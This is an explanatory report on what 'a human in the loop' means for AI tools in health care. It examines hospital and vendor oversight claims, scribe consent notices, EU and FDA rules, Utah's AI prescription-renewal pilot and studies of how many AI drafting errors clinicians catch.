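# Telling patients and clinicians how AI in health care is overseen

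## AI tools in patient care and what people are told about them

Artificial intelligence in patient care is software that estimates a patient's risk, marks up a medical image or writes text that a clinician would otherwise have to write. Software that estimates risk has existed for decades. Software that writes text reached ordinary clinics only around 2023. It runs on large language models, which are programs that learn patterns from a very large body of text and produce new text by repeatedly predicting the next likely fragment. ChatGPT is the best-known product that uses a large language model.

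All of this software makes mistakes, and patients and clinicians reasonably want to know who catches them. Hospitals and vendors often answer that a clinician reviews what the AI produces. That answer fits some tools better than others, because some outputs go to a clinician and others go straight to the patient.

### The tools a patient or clinician is likely to meet

When a patient messages a clinic through its online portal, AI may draft the reply. UC San Diego Health was among the first US health systems to try this, in a pilot with the records company Epic that started in 2023. According to UC San Diego Today's *Introducing Dr. Chatbot*, the model drafts an answer from the patient's message and medical history, and the clinician can edit it for content and tone before sending it. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026)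 examined 35 studies of such drafts and found that clinicians in live pilots used few of them and that nearly all the drafts needed editing.

An ambient scribe records the conversation in the consulting room and drafts the visit note from the recording. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, an account of the Cleveland Clinic's rollout, describes the usual sequence: the patient consents, the software records and drafts, and the clinician reviews, edits and signs. The signed note goes into the medical record, where later clinicians rely on it, and the patient can often read it in the portal.

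Hospitals use AI to condense long patient charts into short summaries. A nurse may read one at the start of a shift, as may a team taking over a patient from another hospital. The first person to read the summary is often the one who acts on it, and may not know the chart. Hospitals also use AI to write discharge summaries, which go to patients.

Risk scores are numbers or alerts. David Kao, a heart specialist at the University of Colorado, explained in a webinar republished by NDTV that the algorithms behind them continuously monitor the electronic record and alert the care team when a patient starts to look worse. A nurse or doctor sees the alert and decides whether to examine the patient, order a test or carry on. In Kao's account, the alert only informs that decision.

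AI image readers mark suspicious areas on a scan, such as a possible lung cancer on a chest X-ray. A radiologist usually sees the mark next to the image, agrees or disagrees, and writes the report. Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026) counted 1,039 imaging tools on the US Food and Drug Administration's list of authorized AI medical devices, nearly 80% of the total.

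Patients see a chatbot's output before any clinician does, and may act on it without a clinician knowing. Some hospitals run their own chatbots, but people also use general products. HIT Consultant, reporting on a warning from the patient-safety organization ECRI, said that over 40 million people a day turn to ChatGPT and similar platforms for health information.

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality describes the clinician as "the final filter" for AI-generated image flags, sepsis warnings and drafted messages. It adds that this depends on people reviewing the output effectively and consistently. A person who asks a chatbot for advice at home has no clinician to check the answer. Kao said that the patient has become the human in the loop and is "probably not a great judge" of the recommendations.

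### Three words for what goes wrong

A hallucination is content in an AI output that its source material does not support, such as a symptom in a visit note that nobody mentioned during the visit. ECRI put chatbots at the top of its list of health technology hazards for 2026, and Sleep Review's coverage of that warning lists invented body parts among the chatbots' failures. An omission is clinically relevant information that an AI leaves out.

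An AI tool has algorithmic bias when its outputs are systematically worse or different for some groups of patients without clinical justification. One common source is training data that includes too few patients from some groups.

Automation bias is a user's tendency to accept automated output with less scrutiny than it needs. It matters here because the reassurance about clinician review depends on the clinician scrutinizing that output.

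### How widely hospitals use them

The best recent count of US hospitals using AI comes from the American Hospital Association's survey of hospital technology. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analyzed 2,203 hospitals' answers from 2025, weighted to represent hospitals nationwide. They found that 81% of hospitals used some kind of AI and 77% used generative AI, which can write text.

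In *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, the same three researchers, Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), found that 31.5% of hospitals used generative AI in 2024, and they expected about half to have it by the end of 2025. Part of the rise to 77% comes from a change in the question. The 2024 figure covers only language models that hospitals had connected to their electronic health record, while the 2025 figure also includes stand-alone products. The share using connected models alone nearly doubled in one year, from 31.5% to 61%. Predictive AI has been common for some time. ONC, the federal office for health information technology, reported that 71% of hospitals had it connected to their records in 2024.

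| Use of AI | Share of US hospitals, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Ambient scribes | 73% |
| Risk scores for inpatients | 70% |
| Risk scores for outpatients who may need follow-up | 59% |
| Help with reading medical images | 55% |
| Writing patient-portal messages | 42% |
| Discharge summaries for patients | 34% |
| Chart summaries for nursing handover | 33% |
| Chatbots for patients | 32% |
| Chart summaries for patients moving between care settings | 26% |

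These figures all come from Richwine and colleagues. A hospital counts as a user if it applies a tool anywhere, so 73% for scribes does not mean that a scribe records 73% of visits. The figures also cover which tools hospitals have and who built them, but not who checks the output or how.

Counts of visits and doctors better show how likely a patient's visit is to involve an AI scribe. *Beyond human ears*, a paper on the risks of scribes, cites one large health system where more than 7,000 physicians used them in over 2.5 million encounters within 14 months. In a Spanish outpatient network, scribes were used in 2.7% of consultations in September 2024 and about 31% in December 2025, according to *Real-world evaluation of an ambient AI scribe in Spanish outpatient care*. *Ambient AI in primary care* found slower uptake among British family doctors. In an online survey of 1,003 of them in August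 2025, 14% already used a scribe and another 39% planned to start soon.

### How patients find out

Whether patients are told about these tools varies from place to place. Jodyn Platt, who studies public trust in health data at the University of Michigan, said in the same webinar as Kao that sometimes nobody tells the patient, and that hospitals increasingly include consent to AI in the general consent to treatment. She advised anyone who wants to know to ask at every visit. In the British survey, 63% of the doctors who used scribes said they routinely sought consent. The Mayo Clinic records conversations between nurses and patients, including in emergency rooms, unless the patient objects. 404 Media's *Mayo Clinic is Using AI to Listen to Emergency Room Visits* reported that some patients probably do not know they are being recorded.

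When organizations do explain how they oversee AI, they tend to do so briefly. The examples below come from a health system, a university hospital, a vendor and the notices clinics give patients about AI scribes.

### "There is no 'send now' button"

Christopher Longhurst, then chief medical and digital officer at UC San Diego Health, described the health system's draft-reply tool in an interview for HealthITAnalytics' *Will Clinicians Become Dependent on Artificial Intelligence Tools?*. He said a clinician who opens a draft can edit it or start a blank reply, but "there is no 'send now' button." In his view, this guarantees that "there's always going to be a human in the loop", since a physician cannot send the draft without editing it. He also said the health system reminds clinicians that they are responsible for the message's contents, as they would be with any template.

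Patients see a shorter version. Each reply that started as an AI draft includes the line "Part of this message was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by", followed by the physician's name (Becker's Hospital Review, *Should health systems disclose when they’re using AI?*). The health system's AI committee had debated whether to include the line, partly because clinicians already use other writing shortcuts without disclosing them.

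Longhurst's argument is about design. It implies that without a one-click option, a physician will work on every draft before sending it. The line at the foot of the message, however, claims that this particular physician read this message and changed it. Many other hospitals could make the same claims. Longhurst, Millen and Tai-Seale (2025) wrote in *A Call for Disclosure When Using AI for Patient Communications* that hundreds of institutions had adopted the tool since their own launch.

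### A university hospital on human review

UC Davis Health, another part of the University of California, published a question-and-answer article for the public titled *Why human review is key to the success of AI in health care*. Courtney Lyles, who directs its health policy research center, stresses "the importance of keeping a human in the loop" in the article, and the rest is mostly about bias. Her study brought together a panel from medicine, epidemiology, behavioral science, engineering and data science. The panel examined which features of medical images a model had relied on, and whether those patterns reflected disease or something else, such as a quirk of the dataset or the way patients interact with a device.

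The article also discusses ambient scribes. In a pilot study at UC Davis, 94.7% of AI-generated notes were free of significant errors, so about one in nineteen had at least one. According to the article, clinicians must therefore keep reviewing the notes to "catch and fix the small number of errors", which it presents as another example of humans in the loop.

The article therefore uses one phrase both for a group of specialists who study a model's behavior over many cases and recommend changes, and for one doctor who reads one note after a visit. It presents human review to the public as a remedy for both bias and errors in the record. A Physicians Practice (2026) piece on how to tell patients about scribes, which draws on UC Davis Health's experience, goes further and says that clinicians check and edit the notes "to ensure complete accuracy".

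### A vendor's claim

Censinet sells software that helps health care organizations manage cybersecurity and other risks. One of the opening key points on its marketing page *Human in the Loop* is that human-in-the-loop AI "reduces errors, prevents automation bias, and strengthens accountability".

The middle item is unusual. The other statements promise that a person will catch the machine's mistakes, while Censinet promises that clinicians will not defer too readily to a system that requires their approval. The list attaches no conditions to this promise, but Censinet discusses them at length in the body of the page. There it warns against "rubber-stamping", recommends that clinicians give reasons for agreeing or disagreeing with the AI, and acknowledges that people who face too many alerts start approving outputs without really evaluating them. Someone who reads only the summary at the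 top, as busy hospital managers might, will miss these conditions.

### What scribe notices promise

Patients probably see statements about AI oversight most often in consent forms and notices for ambient scribes. Hoag, a hospital group in California, has patients sign a one-page form, *Consent to Use of AI Scribe*, dated January 2025. Most of it states who may use the recording, which California law applies, and that Hoag will destroy the recording once the note is final. The only reference to oversight is in a sentence where the patient acknowledges having no access to the recording, only to "the resulting note once signed off on by the provider". By signing, the patient accepts the provider's signature to mean that the note is ready for the record, but the form does not mention that the AI's draft might contain mistakes.

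Other notices promise a careful review as well as a signature. Penn Medicine's *Ambient documentation FAQs* tell patients that the care team has "carefully reviewed and approved" every note before it enters the record. UCSF Health tells them that the provider "carefully checks and edits the note to make sure it is accurate", and asks them to contact the care team if anything in their notes looks wrong. Patients have to trust that these checks are careful. UCSF Health deletes the recordings within 30 days and does not give patients copies, so a patient who doubts a note has to rely on memory.

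Some organizations give clinicians a script to say aloud, so that the clinician personally promises to check the notes. In the California script, from CTRC's *Ambient Listening AI Scribe Consent Guide* (2026), the doctor says "I review and finalize the note myself". In the English script, from NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, the clinician says "I will review and edit these notes" and adds that the tool makes no decisions about the patient's care. The clinician also promises to delete the recording only after confirming that the notes are accurate.

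The University of Calgary gives its clinicians a script for telling patients about the draft. It says the draft "may contain errors or omissions, so I remain responsible for checking it carefully". Patients still have to trust that the doctor will check the draft, but they have at least been told why it needs checking.

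## What "a human in the loop" can mean

People who use the phrase "a human in the loop" often leave open what the human does, which makes it vaguer than a doctor telling a patient "I will check this draft". When Utah officials announced new trials of AI in health care in October 2026, KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) quoted Jim Hotaling, chief innovation officer at University of Utah Health, as saying the tools could improve care "when you bring critical evaluation and have a human in the loop". Two of the three companies in the trials will use AI to prescribe or renew drugs. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), clinicians will at first check each of these prescriptions before it goes out, and in later phases only afterwards. Both arrangements involve a human, but a patient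 would probably want to know which one applied to their own prescription.

### Seven claims in one phrase

People use the phrase for at least seven arrangements, and each can be true while the others are false.

| The claim | True if | False if |
|---|---|---|
| A person reads every output | Someone reads each output in full before anyone uses it | Some outputs reach the record or the patient unread |
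| A person approves every output | Nothing takes effect until someone signs or clicks | The software can act without a signature or click |
| A person monitors the AI and can intervene | Someone is watching while it runs and can stop it in time | Nobody is on duty, or the warning comes after the harm |
| Someone audits a sample later | A reviewer checks a set share of outputs and can get the tool changed | Nobody draws the sample, or nobody acts on the results |
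| A committee chose the tool | A group with the power to refuse it examined the evidence first | The tool arrived in a software update that nobody assessed |
| A patient can reach a person on request | A patient who asks gets a qualified person soon enough to matter | The option is hard to find, or nobody answers |
| A person is legally answerable | A court or licensing board can hold someone responsible for the outcome | The rules excuse everyone involved |

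Reading and approving a note are easy to confuse because a single click can stand for both. Software can hold back a note until someone signs it, but it cannot make that person read it. Clinician review requires a licensed professional to read the output and be able to change or reject it before use.

Gitau (2026) describes in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* how a reviewer can remain "nominally in the loop" while becoming less able to do the job. His example is software that classifies cells in bone marrow samples. A pathologist who leaves the routine cells to the software gets less practice at recognizing them, so may be less likely to notice the software's mistakes. He recommends that designers make it easy to disagree with the AI. If accepting an output takes one click and rejecting it takes ten minutes of retyping, an approval is weak evidence of what the clinician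 thought.

Monitoring helps only if the person watching can intervene in time. Suppose a hospital chatbot answers patients by itself while a nurse watches the conversations. She has to see a dangerous answer before the patient acts on it, which she can probably do when watching one conversation but probably not when watching forty.

A later audit mainly protects future patients. If a reviewer checks one output in twenty, the other nineteen go unread, and the patient whose output is checked may already have followed the advice. A committee's decision to buy a tool is even further removed from any one patient's care, and even a careful decision does not establish whether anyone looked at a particular patient's note. The option to ask for a person relies on the patient to suspect a problem first.

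Saying that a clinician is accountable for an AI's output often sounds like saying that the clinician checks it. In the American Medical Association's *Implement health AI, first decide who's accountable*, the association's Margaret Lozovatsky says that "clinical decision-making must still lie with clinicians". The software developer Fora Soft goes further, writing in its glossary that "a human signature converts probabilistic output into an accountable clinical act". That may be right about accountability, but someone who signs a note without reading it becomes responsible for its errors without correcting them.

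### In, on and out of the loop

The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), a professional body for people who work with health data and software, has tried to clarify these meanings. AMIA's *Proposed Policy Positions* calls the idea of a human in the loop "widely endorsed but poorly defined". The document is about clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians or patients information or advice about a particular person's care.

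A diagram from AMIA arranges three kinds of human role along a scale from more oversight to less:

- **In the loop:** a person reviews and approves the AI's output before anything happens. A draft reply that waits for a nurse to send it belongs here.
- **On the loop:** the AI acts independently while a person supervises and intervenes if needed. The chatbot with a nurse watching belongs here.
- **Out of the loop:** the AI makes a decision and acts on it without human review.

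This scale describes what happens to one output at the time of use. It leaves out the committee that bought the tool and the analyst who studies its errors a year later, so the diagram also shows four loops, which are areas of work where people should have a say. An ambient scribe can illustrate all four.

In the design loop, clinicians and patients help shape the AI scribe, for example by deciding which headings a note should have. In the governance loop, the hospital decides whether to deploy the scribe, who approves it and what evidence they need. The clinical loop is the visit itself, where a doctor accepts, changes or discards the draft note. In the learning loop, someone monitors the scribe after launch, audits its accuracy and its fairness to different groups, and manages updates.

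These terms separate the two kinds of human review at UC Davis Health. The doctor reading a scribe note works in the clinical loop, and the panel of specialists works mostly in the design and learning loops. Neither kind of review can replace the other. If an update makes a scribe drop medication changes slightly more often across a clinic, a doctor who reads only her own notes may never see a pattern. The panel might find it, but will not correct a note written that day.

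AMIA concludes that "clinician checks output" is not enough, because a clinician has limited information during a single encounter. Yet it describes decision support that passes through a clinician as "generally seen as lower risk", and it wants the strictest regulation for fully autonomous systems. This is reasonable as long as the clinician actually assesses the advice. A regulator who goes by the label "human in the loop" alone could classify a tool as lower risk even if its users approve everything unread.

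### One reviewer, several jobs

People may agree that a doctor will read an AI system's output but disagree about what the doctor is reading it for. Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that system designers, patients, health systems and physicians may have very different ideas of what the human is there to do, and that nobody may notice the conflict. His *Comment on Chapters 1 and 4* (2024) appears in a National Bureau of Economic Research book on the economics of AI in health care.

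The most obvious job for a human in the loop is to make the whole system more accurate. A designer with this goal will judge reviewers by their results over thousands of cases. If reviewers are wrong more often than right when they overrule the AI, the designer will want them to overrule it less.

Price suggests that patients, by contrast, would prefer a physician to put the patient's own outcome first, even if that makes the system less accurate or efficient overall. Some patients may also want a human to decide as a matter of dignity, because they do not think a machine should settle such questions about a person, however accurate it is.

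Price points out that physicians may want to stay in control partly because their job security and prestige depend on it. Hospitals may mostly need someone to take responsibility, as UC San Diego Health's clinicians do for AI-drafted messages.

These expectations can conflict over a single message. Suppose a patient asks whether a new symptom matters, and the AI drafts a correct but generic answer. If the doctor sent it after a quick look, a designer would count it as a success, and the hospital would have a named clinician responsible for the message. But the patient may have assumed that the doctor had thought about her in particular, and would be disappointed to learn how little time the doctor spent.

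Price is also concerned about who the reviewer is. Designers and regulators tend to imagine a "time-rich expert", while real clinicians are short of time and may lack the training to catch a system's mistakes. He adds that AI may be most valuable where experts are scarce. He mentions IDx-DR, which tests patients for diabetic eye disease, a job that once required an ophthalmologist. Promising expert review would make little sense there, since the tool is meant to work without the expert. Price argues that designers should sometimes build systems that work safely whoever the human is.

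### What two regulators ask for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets the rules on human oversight for AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. As Gitau notes, these include diagnostic AI. Developers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people who oversee it must be in a position to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

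- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor how it is working;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use an output, or override or reverse it;
- intervene, or stop the system.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires hospitals and other organizations that use high-risk AI systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

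Everything on that list is something a person must be able to do. Article 14 does not require anyone to read each output of a medical AI system, so a person on the loop could satisfy it. The legislators asked for more in one area. For certain systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

Article 14 is also not yet binding. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, so it covers most diagnostic tools. A scribe that only drafts notes may not count as high-risk.

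In 2016 Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, putting it outside the authority of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One condition is that a health professional can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that the professional does not have to rely primarily on them when making decisions about a patient. The exemption does not cover software that analyzes medical images or advises patients directly.

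The FDA explains how it applies this test in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026. It expects developers to tell clinicians plainly what the software is for, what data it uses, how it reaches a recommendation and how well it performed in testing. The main change is to the treatment of software that offers only one recommendation. Price explains that the 2022 version excluded such software from the exemption because people tend to defer to a single answer. The FDA now does not intend to enforce device rules against this software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

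The FDA's test, like Article 14, is about what a clinician could do, so software can pass even if the doctors who use it never open the explanation. This matters more in the United States than in Europe because the FDA does not review software that passes, and the possibility that a clinician will check it replaces a regulator's check. Price doubts it is safe to assume that professionals who are "always pressed for time" will do so, and research on how often reviewers catch errors gives his doubt some support.

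### A scribe note signed in seconds

Suppose a doctor opens a 500-word draft note from an ambient scribe after a visit and signs it five seconds later. Reading it at an ordinary speed would take about two minutes. The doctor has approved the note and is answerable for it, but cannot have read all of it.

Whether the patient was misled depends on what the clinic promised. Hoag's consent form would still be accurate because it mentions only the provider's sign-off, but UCSF Health's promise of a careful check would be false.

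However, the time between opening and signing a note is weak evidence by itself of whether the doctor reviewed it. The doctor may have read the draft earlier in the day and come back only to sign. A note can also sit open for ten minutes while the doctor takes a phone call. A hospital would learn more from the full record of when the doctor opened and edited the note, and from comparing a sample of signed notes with the recordings before the recordings are deleted.

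The doctor in this example at least took part in the conversation, so she knows roughly what the note should contain and might spot an obvious mistake at a glance. A reviewer who has never met the patient doesn't have that advantage.

### An insurer's doctor who approves denials in batches

In 2023 ProPublica published an investigation of the US health insurer Cigna, *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. Cigna used a program that compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and treatments the company considered acceptable for it. If they did not match, the program passed the claim to a company doctor for denial. Doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account, saying that the process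 helped speed up payment for routine procedures and did not deny anyone care because the review came after treatment.

The program was a fairly simple matching tool, but the same arrangement would work with a more advanced one. The arrangement meets the usual definition of a human in the loop because no denial takes effect until a doctor signs, and AMIA's scale would put it at the end with the most oversight. But the doctor adds almost nothing to the decision, because 1.2 seconds is too short to learn anything about the patient.

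An insurer could defend batch approval more honestly by saying that doctors had approved the matching rule, provided they had examined it, tested it on past cases and kept auditing its results. This kind of oversight might be adequate for a cheap test that is almost never useful for a given diagnosis. It would still be wrong to tell a patient that a doctor had reviewed her claim.

### Utah's automated prescription renewals

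Utah's first trial of AI prescription renewals is harder to classify because the human's role is meant to change during the trial. Doctronic, which offers a health chatbot and video visits with doctors, runs the trial. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that state and federal laws do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah agreed to waive its requirements for the trial, and the FDA signaled that it did not plan to intervene.

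A patient who wants a renewal proves their identity and photographs the label of their current medication. The software compares the label with an electronic prescription record and asks the patient about side effects, other drugs and changes in health. It then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. The 192 drugs on the approved list range from vitamins to blood thinners such as apixaban.

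The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed despite its title, sets out three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Reviews every renewal after it has gone to the pharmacy |
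| Three | Everyone after that | Reviews 5–10% of renewals each month |

In Phase One, physicians are in the loop. In Phase Two, they still review every case, but a patient may have collected the drug before anyone finds a mistake. In Phase Three, no physician will look at 90–95% of renewals unless the software, the patient or a pharmacist refers the case. A pharmacist still has to dispense the drug and will see that the renewal came from an AI system. This keeps a professional between the software and the patient, but the pharmacist will not have repeated the assessment.

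The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the trial's immediate suspension in April. Its members argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, because a patient may have new side effects or no longer benefit from the drug. They also objected to learning of the trial only after it had begun. The state refused to suspend it. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill decision, so the program was "already operating safely at the standard of care". That answers the objection about reassessment for Phase One, but it does not justify the later phases, when a physician will no longer review each renewal first. For those, the state is relying on the results of Phase One.

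The early results are encouraging but limited. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the rest, the reviewer asked for more information and a second physician looked at the case. At least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent review.

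Those physicians also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the software failed to ask about something important, a reviewer might not know it was missing. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined the related question of whether the trial should depend on access to the patient's existing health record.

Doctronic was still in Phase One after seven months. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that there were "doctors in the loop, but the AI is still doing all the work". In October, the Hungarian news report *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (Origo, 2026) found that a doctor had to approve every renewal the AI recommended. Yet a March article in JAMA Health Forum, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), described the software as "an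 autonomous AI agent". That description fits the plan for Phase Three better than the service patients have used so far.

Accounts of the phases differ too. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each category, but the agreement refers to the first 250 patients. Fierce Healthcare reported that Doctronic would check only 10% of cases in Phase Two, but the agreement requires all of them to be reviewed. The state can amend the plan in writing, so the terms may have changed.

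The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase but sets no score that Doctronic must reach to move to the next. Utah has been more specific with Nolla Health, whose app will prescribe acne treatments. Holland & Knight report that two physicians will review each of its prescriptions at first. To advance, the app must agree with the reviewing physicians at least 95% of the time and must never miss a case that it should have stopped or referred to a physician. Doctronic's 91% would be too low, although the two trials may count agreement differently.

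Legal responsibility does not depend on how much a clinician checks either. Under the agreement, Utah's licensing division will not discipline a Doctronic clinician who relies on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber" and has no direct contact with the patient. A renewal could therefore carry the name of a doctor who never looked at it. Patients can still sue if the software harms them.

Before a renewal begins, Doctronic must tell patients that they are dealing with generative AI, how it will use their data and where they can complain. It must also let them ask for a physician's review at any point. It does not have to tell them whether a physician will check the renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, so patients in Phase One and Phase Three could receive the same notice.

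## The argument that clinician review makes AI safe

Hospitals that reassure patients by saying a clinician checks AI-drafted messages and notes rely on the same argument as the Utah officials who defended the Doctronic trial. Spelled out, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A clinician reviews every output.
2. The clinician has the time and information to judge it.
3. The clinician notices the errors.
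4. The clinician corrects the errors they notice.
5. So few errors reach patients.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. They don't have to be perfectly true, because "few" allows for some errors, but a serious weakness in any one of them lets errors through even if the others are true. For example, a doctor can read every word of a note and still sign it without recognizing a mistake.

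### The case for relying on review

Clinicians were checking machine-written text long before large language models existed. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (2018) followed 217 dictated notes from two health care organizations. The software's drafts had an error rate of 7.4%, which fell to 0.4% after a professional transcriptionist edited them and to 0.3% after a physician reviewed them. *For the record*, a 2026 review of voice technology in clinical documentation, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

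Most of the improvement in the 217 notes came from the transcriptionists. The physicians removed only about a quarter of the errors that remained, though these may have been the hardest to spot. An ambient scribe's draft normally goes straight to the physician, who would have to do the transcriptionist's job as well.

There is some evidence that physicians can catch errors in AI drafts. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (2025), six physicians wrote discharge notes with the help of AI drafts. An audit of 50 drafts found one that described a splint and a dressing nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians deleted the invented treatment, and the least experienced one left it in.

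The same audit found six drafts that had left something out. The physicians had also written notes on these cases without AI, and 21 of those 36 notes left out the same item. It is therefore fairer to compare a reviewed AI draft with the note a tired doctor would have written at the end of a shift than with a perfect note.

A clinician and an AI may also do better together than either does alone. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) examined 23 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In one, eye specialists answered questions about the retina, and the answers they produced with GPT-4's help scored higher for quality than both their own unaided answers and the chatbots'. If the doctor and the software tend to make different mistakes, each can make up for the other's.

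### How many errors get through

A simple formula shows how much depends on each premise:

**residual error = error rate × (1 − share reviewed × share of errors noticed × share of those corrected)**

The three shares multiplied together give the proportion of errors that review removes. Whatever remains reaches patients.

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI writes 10,000 drafts and 2% of them (200) are hazardous, meaning that they contain an error that could seriously harm a patient. Suppose also that clinicians correct every error they notice.

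| Drafts that clinicians review | Errors they notice in those drafts | Hazardous drafts that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 10 |
| 100% | One third | About 133 |
| 70% | One third | About 153 |

In both of the first two cases, a hospital could truthfully say that a clinician reviews every draft, yet patients would receive about 13 times as many hazardous drafts in the second. If clinicians notice only a third of errors, getting them to read the last 30% of drafts would catch only about 20 more hazardous drafts. Raising the share of errors they notice from a third to 95% would catch over 80 more, even if they still skipped 30% of the drafts.

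The error rate matters just as much, and 2% may be too low for some tools. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians assessed 356 drafts from the UC Davis Health scribe pilot and found an error carrying a risk of serious harm in 19 of them (5.3%). At that rate, 10,000 drafts would include about 530 hazardous ones, and clinicians who noticed a third of those would miss about 350.

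An even higher figure comes from Hu and colleagues' review, where cancer doctors in one study judged that about 7% of GPT-4's draft replies to invented patient messages posed a risk of severe harm or death. Both figures depend on what the raters considered serious. They also describe older software (the UC Davis pilot ran in the summer of 2024), and current tools may do better or worse.

### Does a clinician read every output?

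In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed 126 physicians, nurses and other staff at a large teaching hospital in Timișoara, Romania. Fifty-six used generative AI for clinical documents at least once a week. Most of them used ChatGPT, mainly for referral letters and discharge summaries.

On average, the regular users said they checked about 70% of the AI's outputs line by line before putting them in a patient's record. Thirty-six of the 56 (64%) had encountered at least one clinically relevant error, which the questionnaire defined as one that could have affected a patient's diagnosis, treatment, follow-up or safety if it had entered the record uncorrected.

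Nearly three quarters of these users worried about factual errors, and average trust in the software's accuracy was only 44 on a scale from 0 to 100. But they also estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day, and checking every line would presumably take up some of that time.

The survey covers one hospital, and only 46% of the people invited responded. Those interested in AI may have been more likely to respond. The 70% is the users' own estimate, and people tend to describe their habits favorably. The 64% doesn't measure how often the software makes mistakes, because someone who saw one error in a year counts the same as someone who sees one every week. Most of the users had also used a general chatbot, and only about one in five knew of any guidance from the hospital. Users might read more carefully at a hospital that installs its own tool and requires a signature.

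Clinicians may also have looked at the other 30%. A doctor might skim a routine letter and check only the drug doses. Stoiacovici and colleagues acknowledge that their survey cannot distinguish such sensible selection from complacency, so the 70% in the worked example is a rough proxy for careful reading.

Software can record what clinicians change, but these records are easy to misread, because a clinician may read a note and find nothing to change. In the UC Davis pilot, physicians left 143 of 960 AI scribe notes (about 15%) unchanged. Many of those notes probably needed no changes, since physicians had no concerns about 68% of the notes they formally assessed.

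Physicians also varied widely in how much they edited. One changed 1.9% of the AI's words on average, and another changed 69.3%. The one who edited more may have been more careful, or may have disliked the AI's style.

### Does the clinician have enough time and information?

Primary care physicians receive almost 50 electronic messages from patients a day, according to Biro and Ratwani in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*. They work at MedStar Health, a hospital group, and study how people use medical technology. At three minutes per message, that volume would take a physician about two and a half hours a day. AI-drafted replies are supposed to reduce this load, so their appeal depends on review being quick.

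So far, drafts have saved little time. Hu and colleagues found no significant change in reply times in the early pilots that measured them, and clinicians in one pilot spent longer reading. The drafts were also longer than replies people wrote themselves. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that drafts saved about 20 seconds per reply, or 7%, in a later study at New York University, though reviewing and editing may partly cancel out the saving.

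These results will disappoint a hospital hoping for efficiency, but they might mildly reassure patients, since they are at least consistent with clinicians taking time over the drafts. If a tool halved reply times, there would be more reason to doubt that clinicians were reading its drafts closely.

A Dartmouth study helps explain why the savings are small. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) collected 146,000 patient messages to clinics, each paired with a clinician's reply. They trained AI models on about 144,000 of these pairs and drew on the rest to build test sets of 100 to 300 messages each.

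The researchers estimated how much editing a draft would need by comparing it with a reply that a clinician had written to the same message. A separate AI model checked each sentence of the clinician's reply for matching content in the draft. Content found only in the clinician's reply counted as an addition the clinician would have to make, and content found only in the draft counted as a deletion.

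This gives two measures. Precision is the share of the draft that the clinician could keep, and recall is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contained. The final score combines them:

**score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)**

The score is low if either recall or precision is low, so a long draft can't score well just by covering everything. The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with extra instructions, had an overall score of 0.26. Its drafts included less than half of what the clinician wanted to say (recall of 0.43), and about four fifths of their text had no match in the clinician's reply (precision of 0.20). The researchers interpret the best models' scores as a 25–26% reduction in editing.

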